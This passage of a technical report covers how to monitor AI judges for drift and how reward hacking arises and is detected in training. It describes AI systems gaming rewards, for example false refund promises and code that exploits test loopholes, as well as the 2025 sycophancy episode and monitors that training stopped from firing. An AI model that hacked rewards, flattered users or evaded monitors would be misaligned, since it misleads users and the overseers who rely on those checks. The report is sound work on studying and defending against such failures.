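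Adding 1 and halving keeps *g* between 0 and 1, and a judge that agrees with people scores 0.5. Before monitoring starts, the judge grades every anchor once, and the average gap becomes the baseline, *q*. The judge can therefore be generous or harsh from the start, as long as it stays equally so. To bet that it has become stricter, the monitor updates its wealth after each anchor:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (q − g))

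A second bet, with *g* − *q* in place of *q* − *g*, detects whether the judge has become more lenient. The table shows an invented run in which the judge used to grade 0.05 higher than people on average, so *q* is 0.525. New instructions have lowered its grades by 0.15 on average, and λ is 1.5.

| Anchor | Human grade | Judge's grade | g | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.225 | 1.23 |
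| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.038 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.850 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.225 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.225 | 1.62 |

At this rate, the wealth would reach 100 after about 48 anchors, or 240 live outputs. The limit is 100 because Li places ten bets, one in each direction on each of five criteria, and accepts a 10% chance that any of them ever gives a false alarm (10 / 0.1). The process for live outputs uses 30 separate bets, one for each of five criteria in each of six topics, so its limit is 300 (30 / 0.1).

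A stricter judge also lowers the grades of live outputs, which makes the product look worse. Both alarms may then go off, in either order, so the rule includes a guard window of *W* outputs:

- The verdict is "none" if neither alarm goes off.
- It is "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off first, or no more than *W* outputs after the live alarm.
- It is "system" if the live alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow within *W* outputs.

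A change in the product cannot alter a fixed item or its human grade, so apart from false alarms, only a changed judge can set off the anchor alarm. A change in either the product or the judge can set off the live alarm. If both have changed, the rule is meant to return "judge", because the company can't trust the live alarm until it has checked the judge.

### How well the verdicts held up

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistant answers and one of summaries of Reddit posts. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. Li repeated each condition 60 times.

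The first test replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as a provider might do without notice. This raised average grades by at most 0.07. The monitor returned "judge" in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. A separate comparison, which counts only alarms after the change, gives a detection rate of 97% on assistant answers, so two of the 60 alarms probably came before the change. The monitor never attributed the change to the system, but this was an easy case because the live process tests only for falling quality, and a more lenient judge can't set it off.

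A stricter judge is the harder test for the monitor. Li kept the same model as the judge but told it to reserve top marks for flawless work and to choose the lower of two grades when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse. The table gives the number of runs in which the monitor wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system.

| Guard window | Assistant answers | Summaries |
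|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the widest window, the monitor gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers. It did better on summaries because the new instructions lowered their grades further, so the anchor alarm came sooner. But with a wide window, a team must wait another 300 outputs before it can blame the product. The count of 110 also slightly overstates how well the method worked, because in 53 of those runs the product had declined and the "judge" verdict, though correct under the rule, did not report it.

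The monitor's performance depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, and one regrading after every 20 outputs, it caught the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li simulated a much stricter judge, the sparse anchors usually detected the change, but too late. In 48 to 50 of every 60 runs on assistant answers, the live alarm had already gone off and the guard window had closed, so the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system. A company that grades more live outputs without adding anchors makes this mistake more likely, because the live alarm goes off sooner and the anchor alarm does not.

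Li also compared the anchor process with two older methods on the same anchor grades. The first, a rolling z-test that Li calls the industry default, checks whether the average gap in recent anchors differs from the baseline. Run after every anchor at a 5% false-alarm rate, it raised false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing changed, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. The betting process did so in 3%. The second method, Page–Hinkley, raised false alarms in 8% of streams after Li calibrated it on 60 unchanged ones, but it caught the version change in only 8% of runs on assistant answers and 40% on summaries.

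The monitor is better at recognizing that the product has not declined than at detecting when it has. When only the product declined, the monitor returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers, missed the decline in 17 and attributed it to the judge in two. Using the monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything. The 60 runs reuse the same roughly 1,500 outputs and the same few judge changes, so they show how much the result depends on the order in which outputs arrive, but provide less evidence about how the monitor would handle other changes.

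### Why pooled scores missed a fault in one topic

Li simulated the product's decline by making only the creative-writing answers worse. After the change, these were unhelpful answers that the cheap judge had overrated. A test that pooled all topics never detected the milder version of this decline, even when the strong judge graded 30% of outputs. With the same number of grades, separate tests for each topic detected it in about 73% of runs.

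Averaging grades across all outputs can hide a fault in one category. If creative writing makes up a sixth of outputs and its average grade falls by 0.24, the overall average falls by only 0.04. The test tolerates a fall of 0.05, so more data would not justify an alarm. Testing each category separately requires a higher limit, 300 instead of 50, because there are six times as many bets. But wealth grows by multiplication, so a winning bet needs only about 46% more grades to reach it.

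The anchors have the same weakness, because Li pools them across topics. If a new version of the judge is stricter only about code, most anchors will show no change. Dividing 200 anchors among six topics would leave about 33 for each, too few to detect a small shift quickly. The process also tracks only the average gap on each criterion. If a judge changed as Gemma did, becoming stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, that average could barely move even though different outputs would pass. A company could guard against this by tracking good and bad anchors separately, but that would require more bets.

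### What anchors cannot show

An unchanged judge gives the same anchors the same grades, apart from random variation, no matter how badly it grades new kinds of output. The table compares the monitor's likely result with what has actually happened.

| What has happened | Anchor gap | Live grades | Likely verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product got worse | Steady | Fall | System | Yes |
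| The judge became stricter | Changes | Fall | Judge | Yes |
| The product got worse and the judge more lenient | Changes | Steady | Judge | Yes, but the decline stays hidden |
| A fixed judge is too harsh on a new kind of output | Steady | Fall | System | No |
| A fixed judge overlooks a new kind of failure | Steady | Steady | None | No |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous for the support company because nothing prompts anyone to look. Good evidence shows that judges can fail this way. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Every judge was less accurate on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Training on the newer answers helped, but the judges still did worse on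 questions they had not seen in training. The judges were small models trained for the task, so a large general-purpose judge may lose less accuracy.

Fresh human labels can reveal that an AI judge is unreliable. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a set of judges at Meta that grade AI agents serving businesses' customers. A judge's net detection rate is the share of faulty conversations it flags minus the share of sound ones it flags, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that flags at random scores 0. After the judges had been in use for more than a year, the first audit against human labels on live conversations found a rate of −0.022 for faults in the agent's own abilities. Each component had looked acceptable in its own tests, and human reviewers had made up for the errors of the judges they worked alongside.

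The net detection rate is also the slope that links the judge's count of faults to the true one:

share flagged = share of sound conversations flagged + net detection rate × true share of faults

At a rate of 0.55, which Meta's judges reached by the final audit, a 10-point rise in faults raises the flagged share by 5.5 points, while at a rate of zero it has no effect. Nobody had run such an audit before, so we can't tell whether the judges had lost their accuracy or never had it. We also can't tell what caused the improvement, because Meta changed the judges, the guidelines and the raters' training over the same period.

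Anchors and fresh labels together can separate the three explanations for a fall in grades. If people also fail more of the recent outputs and the gap between the judge's grades and theirs is steady, the product has probably got worse. If the gap has changed on both recent outputs and anchors, the judge has changed. If it has changed on recent outputs but not on anchors, either an unchanged judge is failing on new cases or the people doing the labelling have changed. Luo and Gao therefore investigate both judges and raters when accuracy drops. They also mix items with known answers into the raters' work, and these tests led them to reassign reviewers more than 70 times.

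Anchors can also go out of date. If the company changes its refund policy and updates the judge's instructions to match, the judge will disagree with anchors that people labelled under the old policy, and the alarm will go off even though the judge has improved. The company then needs new labels and a new baseline. It should have the same judge grade the old and new anchors at the same time, so that it doesn't mistake the change of anchors for a change of judge. Luo and Gao keep one collection that they renew from audited live conversations and a static one for testing new versions of the judge.

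Public anchors may leak into a later judge's training data. A judge that had memorised the anchors' human grades could match them perfectly and still grade live outputs badly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for similar leaks of exam questions by giving models a few solved questions and letting them continue writing. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in a public coding test and 85% of those in a science test, word for word and with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the coding problems and none of the science ones. Nobody has shown that a judge memorised human ratings, but both of Li's datasets are public, so a company would be safer with anchors from its own unpublished conversations.

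### Weekly checks by human raters

Netflix tests its judges on new outputs every week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short messages explaining why it recommends a title. It produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week during a five-week trial. Three judges each checked one essential requirement. The system rewrote a failed message up to three times using the judge's reasons, and dropped it if it still failed.

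Each week, people rated about 300 of these messages. The sample included messages that had passed at once, passed after rewriting or been dropped, and it favoured newer titles, where the judges were most likely to struggle. At least three people rated each message, and the majority verdict counted as correct. Netflix then compared the judge and each rater with that majority, and set a minimum for the judge:

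minimum = raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters agree with the majority on 92%, 88% and 84% of messages, their average is 88% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge needs at least 80%, two standard deviations below the average. In a harder week, with scores of 90%, 80% and 70%, the minimum drops to 60%. It is meant to drop, so that the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. However, a single careless rater would lower it in the same way, and a standard deviation from three people is very imprecise. The minimum is also biased upwards, because each rater's own vote helps to decide the majority, which raises the raters' scores but not the judge's.

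The judges stayed above the minimum on every measure throughout the trial, including on new titles. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that they were stable. The measure Netflix cares about most is the share of bad messages that the judge rejects. If people rejected 10% of the weekly sample, that share would be estimated from about 30 messages, and the estimate would have a standard error of 7 percentage points if the true value were 80%.

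Reading the messages revealed faults that did not show up in the scores. Some messages compared stand-up comedy specials that shared genre labels but had very different cultural settings. Others met every essential requirement but were still confusing. Raters and judges work from the same guidelines, so a gap in the guidelines can mislead both while their agreement stays high. When a fault recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines and then retune the judges to match.

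Kong and colleagues also suggest that a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass indicates a problem with the system that writes the messages, not with the judge. They base this on an experiment in which a weaker writing model had a much lower pass rate under the same judge. But a stricter judge would also lower the pass rate, so this inference is safe only if the judge has not changed. The weekly ratings could distinguish the two cases by showing whether people are also failing more first drafts.

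The developers of RecGPT, another recommendation system, check their judge less often. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes comparing the judge with experts' labels on recent outputs at major version updates, and training it further if agreement has dropped substantially. This schedule could miss failures between updates caused by changes in users' behaviour.

### Repairing a judge's instructions

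When a company knows that its judge disagrees with people, it can rewrite the judge's instructions. Kleinkop and colleagues tested automatic methods for rewriting them on conversations between shoppers and chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5. Each test had 500 conversation turns. The judge model stayed fixed, but the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. At six scheduled points, a program used the ratings so far to look for better instructions.

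In one method, a stronger model drafted twelve new sets of scoring instructions, and the program kept whichever set, old or new, did best on a small test. With GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, on one type of stream, the median error shortly before the shift was 0.37 points, 58% lower than with the original instructions. Just after the shift it was 0.66, 12% higher than with the original instructions. By the end it had fallen to 0.52, 25% lower than with the original. The rewriting had probably fitted the instructions too closely to the earlier cases, though the experiment does not prove this. Across all methods and both judge models, all twelve combinations beat the original instructions by the end, but ten had not regained the advantage they held before the shift.

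The timing of rewrites also affected the error. When the program rewrote the instructions as soon as the average error over 20 ratings reached 0.4, the same method's overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. A slower trigger, which waited for an average error of 0.6 over 50 ratings, gave 0.56. With the quick trigger, the program also rewrote the instructions more often, which costs more. All of these results assume that a correct human rating arrives immediately after every item. The support company, with 100 audits a month, would need five months to collect as many ratings as one of these tests used.

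Each repair also changes the judge. After rewriting the instructions, the company has to regrade its anchors and set a new baseline, or the anchor alarm may go off because of the repair. It should also grade a batch of old conversations with both the old and the new instructions, to tell how much of the next month's change in the pass rate comes from the new wording.

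## Reward signals that training pushes against

Google Flu Trends' estimates and the payroll survey's job count failed as proxies for outside reasons, such as a new search feature or a change in which businesses replied. Nobody was trying to raise those numbers. Training an AI system against a reward model, by contrast, searches for outputs that score highly. Some score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model scores them too highly for their quality. Training makes both kinds more common, so raising the score can itself cause it to stop tracking quality, as Goodhart's law predicts.

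*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong training pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. High scores for these outputs depend more on surface features and less on quality, so the search for high scores tends to end where the reward model is least reliable.

Suppose the support company trains its assistant to raise a reward model's prediction of customer satisfaction. If customers liked the few early replies that promised an instant refund, training will make such promises more common, whether or not the refund arrives. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the system earns a high proxy reward without doing what its developers wanted. The score would rise steadily during training, just as it would if the assistant were getting better.

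### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurements on which most later work builds. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a synthetic substitute:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its score was the gold reward.
2. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the better one in each.
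3. The researchers used these comparisons to train and test smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which the optimisation never used.

The experiments optimised the proxy reward using reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves it unchanged. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

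To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed this curve:

gold reward = d × (α − β ln d)

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of gold scores, with the starting model at zero. α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly they shrink. Larger proxy models had a smaller β.

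With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope of the curve is 0.6 − 0.4 ln *d*. It reaches zero when ln *d* = 1.5, so the gold reward peaks near *d* = 4.5. The gain returns to zero when ln *d* = 2.5, at about *d* = 12. Gao and colleagues found that proxy rewards eventually rose roughly linearly with *d*. The table assumes a rise of 1.2 points per unit of *d*.

| d | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
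|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 64 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 144 | 14.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 225 | 18.0 | −1.2 | 19.2 |

The gap between the proxy and gold rewards opens long before the gold reward starts to fall, so a gap alone does not show that training has begun to do harm. The two rewards rise together until the gold reward peaks, after which each further gain on the proxy makes the outputs worse. Subtracting the latest known gap, as in the recalibration of Flu Trends, would correct the proxy's level but would not stop the decline.

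Random error in the proxy cannot explain the peak in the gold reward. Suppose the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise followed bell curves with equal variance. Half of every gain on the proxy would then be real, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

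The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* curve, d × (α − βd), to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it predicted results for up to 60,000 well. But no single KL divergence is a safe limit for every method, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar gain. Penalising KL divergence during training worked like stopping early, keeping the model closer to its starting point without improving the gold reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

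They also calculated the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimization. With *k* equal rounds, the formula adds β × d × ln *k* to the gold reward. In the example, four rounds would raise the gold reward at *d* = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. The gold reward was itself a model's score, so the experiment does not measure any difference between that score and what people want.

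### What later work has added

Some training methods learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the same curve fits these methods' results. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

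More preference data delays the peak, though not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with *M* comparisons and a KL limit of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once the KL divergence from the starting model (*K*) exceeds the natural log of the number of comparisons (ln *M*), moving further from that model brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Other things being equal, doubling the useful KL limit therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million.

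Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm did about as well as its square root. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a new one. Their best-of-*n* tests stopped at 8,192 responses, a KL divergence of about 8, and training can reach much higher divergences.

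Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of relaxing this penalty when the proxy contains errors. The optimal solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(proxy reward / λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the proxy overrates an output by some error, that output's multiplier is too large by a factor of exp(error / λ).

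Suppose one in 10,000 of the assistant's replies is a false promise, and the reward model gives false promises one point more than all other replies, which get equal scores.

| Penalty λ | Multiplier for false promises | Their share after optimisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 |

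Halving the penalty λ from 1 to 0.5 has almost no effect on how often the model makes false promises, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 changes them from a rare fault to the usual reply. At λ = 0.2, false promises are already about 150 times as common as at the start, yet the average KL divergence is tiny, so a developer who monitored only that average could easily overlook them.

The loss from proxy error levels off, since no output can make up more than 100% of replies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe this loss as growing exponentially, but only the multiplier in their theory does. The theory also describes a perfect optimiser, and common training methods fell well short of that optimum in their experiments. They did not test reward hacking itself.

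The same theory shows when averaging several reward models helps. Independent errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but an error that all the models share does not shrink. Reward models often start from the same language model and learn from similar data, so they are likely to share errors. Their agreement on a high score is therefore weak evidence that the output deserves it.

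None of these formulas predicts when a particular run will go wrong. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding models and found that detectable hacking began at substantially different points in training, even in repeated runs of the same recipe. How often the model hacked at the start did not determine when this happened. They therefore use a handful of smaller runs to predict a range of likely onsets. They used these predictions to choose the order of training tasks and found schedules that allowed 96.6% longer training without hacking.

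### A correlation that training can destroy

A developer might check a reward model before training by comparing its scores with people's judgements. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this kind of check. It has two parts:

- The proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting system, which they call the base policy.
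- Optimising the proxy produces a system that earns less true reward than the base policy did.

In one traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, so speed looks like a good proxy for commute time. But a system optimised for speed produced longer commutes than typical human drivers did.

The definition requires the gold reward to fall below its starting level, not just below its peak. On the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward falls from *d* = 4.5 onwards but stays above the starting level until about *d* = 12. A model at *d* = 8 is therefore over-optimised but not reward hacking under this definition.

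The correlation can vanish even if the reward model never changes. In an invented example, an assistant gives three kinds of reply, and training changes only how often it gives each.

| Reply | Proxy reward | True reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 2 | 2 | 49.5% | 5% |
| Helpful | 8 | 8 | 49.5% | 35% |
| False promise | 10 | 0 | 1% | 60% |

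Training changes the correlation between proxy and true reward from 0.95 to −0.46. The average proxy reward rises from 5.1 to 8.9, while the average true reward falls from 5.0 to 2.9. Each kind of reply gets the same two scores as before, so a fixed anchor set of the starting model's replies would still show a correlation of 0.95. Only a sample of the current model's replies can reveal the change. The check before training was also fragile, because a random sample of 100 replies would contain no false promises 37% of the time.

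The correlation can fall even when training improves the assistant. If training only removed unhelpful replies, the remaining replies would vary less, and less variation alone can lower the correlation, as with phone mobility data. A developer therefore also needs to compare the trained model's average true reward with the starting model's.

Some researchers try to prevent reward hacking by training against many possible proxies at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses all proxies sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so a system gains less from exploiting any one proxy's quirks.

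### Scoring current outputs with a better measure

The most direct detector is a held-out gold score, which the developer gets by scoring a sample of the current model's outputs with a better measure that training does not use. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can be used to find when hacking begins. The researchers added biases to an AI judge, so they could score every output both with and without the bias. They counted hacking as having begun at the first step where the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring outputs using the shortcut that the bias rewarded had both passed a threshold. Requiring both makes sense because a gap can open while quality is still rising. Models picked up biases towards a certain tone or vocabulary early, and learned to praise their own answers later.

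In ordinary training nobody has a bias-free version of the judge, so the gold score has to come from people, account records or more thorough tests. Finding the peak takes many labels because the gold-score curve is nearly flat there. Between *d* = 4.5 and *d* = 6 in the earlier example, the gold reward falls by only 0.09 standard deviations. To make that fall twice its standard error, the developer would need about 900 labelled outputs from each checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints answer the same prompts.

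Combining labels with the reward model's scores, as in prediction-powered inference, helps least when the scores track the true rewards poorly, which is when the developer most needs help. With plenty of unlabelled outputs and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 minus the squared correlation between scores and true rewards. In the false-promises example, that factor is about 0.10 before training and 0.79 after it. If the true rewards varied as much as before, the developer would need about seven times as many labels after training to reach the same variance.

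### Stress tests of the evaluator

Stress tests look for undeserved points without asking people to grade every output. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each output in two ways and have the same judge score the results. Five versions change only the format, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points, and keep the length within 5%. Five others keep the format and paraphrase the text or extract its key information. The researchers vary length in a separate test. They then calculate

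format share = loss from changing the format / (loss from changing the format + loss from changing the content)

A high share suggests that the output owed its score to its format. For one honest summary, the format loss was 0.08 and the content loss was 0.15, giving a share of 0.35. For a repetitive summary full of bullet points, the losses were 0.31 and −0.12, giving a share of 1.6, although the paper describes the share as lying between 0 and 1. More seriously, automatic checks require the text rewritten for the content test to keep its meaning, so a good judge should barely change its score. A small content loss may therefore reflect a good paraphrase rather than a judge that ignores content.

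Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors and compared the result with human labels on 1,200 outputs. They report that people also considered 74.2% of the flagged outputs to be gaming (precision), and that the method flagged 78.6% of the gaming outputs (recall). These figures match the best of eight combinations of task and judge, while the averages across all eight are about 72% and 76%.

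As training went on, the correlation between GPT-4's grades and people's fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The combined method gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before people began to notice a decline in quality. Akter and colleagues describe the method as needing no new human labels after an initial calibration, although one of its parts tracks this same correlation between the judge's grades and people's. Tracking the correlation without the stress test did almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.73. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

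The paper's results for games and simulated robots need more caution. Their precision (78.4%) and recall (81.7%) are identical to the figures the same three researchers reported a year earlier for a different set of six detectors, in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025).

A stress test also covers only the features its designers thought to vary. A false refund promise in a plain paragraph would keep its high score when the format changed, so testers would attribute the score to content.

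### Signals from inside the model

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while producing text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used activations to look for reward hacking before an answer is complete. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. Finally, they averaged the classifier's estimates over the words of each answer.

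The researchers then tried the monitor on models it had never seen, trained with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The evidence covers one dataset and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and no humans checked GPT-4o's verdicts. Because the classifier learned to tell which dataset a model had been trained on, it may partly detect that dataset's style. Nobody knows how well it would recognise kinds of hacking absent from the dataset. The method also needs access to activations, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually lacks.

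In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether a model had learned what its proxy would accept. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. In one, a program could return an object that compares as equal to any correct answer. They computed the gold score with a complete set of tests that they did not use in training.

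At each checkpoint, the model answered three questions about every solution in a fixed set: whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. Two AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of known hacks for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions.

| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 100 | The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 |
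| About 124 | The probe score passed 0.35 |
| About 164 | Hacks reached a sustained 25% of outputs |
| End of training | 0.86 of outputs passed the proxy tests and 0.12 passed the gold tests |

The probe score signalled sustained hacking about 40 steps in advance. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, those with a high probe score had a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. This warning is useful when no gold score is available. A developer with a gold score might have been warned just as early, because the gold pass rate began to fall before the probe score reached its threshold. Beigi and colleagues compared the probe with the hacking rate, not with the fall in the gold pass rate.

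When the researchers switched a model that was already hacking to the gold reward, hacks fell from 40% to 3% of outputs, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 from the original starting point. The model had retained what it had learned about the loopholes, which the probe could show but the gold score and hacking rate could not.

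For the same reason, a high probe score does not prove that a model is hacking now. A good programmer can also spot a weak test without exploiting it. The questions covered only loopholes the researchers knew about, and the method depends on the model answering openly. Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) found that training on a flawed reward can by itself leave reasoning traces uninformative about hacking.

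The table compares the four kinds of detector.

| Detector | What it needs | Best evidence | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out gold score | Better labels for current outputs | Shows the fall in quality directly | Faults that the gold measure also overlooks |
| Stress test | Rewritten outputs and repeated grading | About 72% precision and 76% recall, combined with other detectors | Features that nobody varied |
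| Activation monitor | Access to activations and examples of hacking | F1 of 0.76 to 0.95 against an AI judge | New kinds of hacking |
| Probe of what the model has learned | Known hacks and honest answers | A lead of about 40 steps over sustained hacking | Unknown loopholes, and knowledge the model doesn't use |

### When a held-out score stops being independent

Developers save many checkpoints during training and often release the one with the best held-out score. That score is then no longer an independent estimate of the chosen model's quality, even though training never used it.

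Suppose the support company saves 20 checkpoints that each solve 70% of problems, and audits 100 conversations with each. Each audit has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average. If the company reports that score, it will overstate the checkpoint's true rate by about 9 points because of chance.

Real differences between checkpoints reduce the problem but do not remove it. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of an apparent advantage is genuine when the true values and the noise both follow a bell curve:

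genuine share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the noise)

If the checkpoints' true solved shares have a standard deviation of 2 points, true differences account for 4 / (4 + 21), or 16%, of the variance in their scores. The highest score will be about 79%, but the expected solved share of the checkpoint that earned it is only 71.5%. Auditing 100 new conversations with that checkpoint would give an unbiased estimate of its true share.

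Auditing new conversations does not help if the auditors make the same mistake every time. For example, they might count a refund as paid once the assistant enters it in the account, though some payments later fail. Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score then favours assistants that enter refunds which will not go through. Choosing among 20 checkpoints applies little optimisation pressure, but the pressure grows if the company also uses the audits to choose training data, settings and reward models over many runs.

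Training directly against a detector puts far more pressure on it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors that read activations. After a monitor's output was used as a direct penalty in training, that monitor raised no alarms on known hacking responses, even though their text had not changed. This happened with each of four monitors, in all three runs. When the monitor was instead used to adjust the reward, two kinds of monitor still flagged nearly all the hacking responses, with few false alarms. This is probably because a direct penalty lets training alter the activations that the monitor reads, while a lower reward mainly discourages the behaviour.

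A developer can keep the final check independent of checkpoint selection by using one set of labels to choose a checkpoint and another, ideally from different raters with different instructions, to test only the chosen model. If that model does badly and the developer picks another checkpoint, the second set has also influenced the selection, so the next final check needs new labels.

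## Behavioural metrics of assistants and agents in use

Developers seldom have a gold score for an assistant's work once it is in use. They mostly rely on measures that are easy to record, such as users' ratings, the amount of work an agent produces, or how often a model misbehaves in safety tests.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and later, at greater length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

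OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid reply scores 7 on the main signal and 6 with users, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 8. Two separate changes each reduce the main signal's weight by 12 percentage points.

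| | Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Either change alone | 48% | 52% | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Both changes | 36% | 64% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

A developer who tests each change separately sees candid replies stay ahead. Training starts to favour flattery only when both changes are in place.

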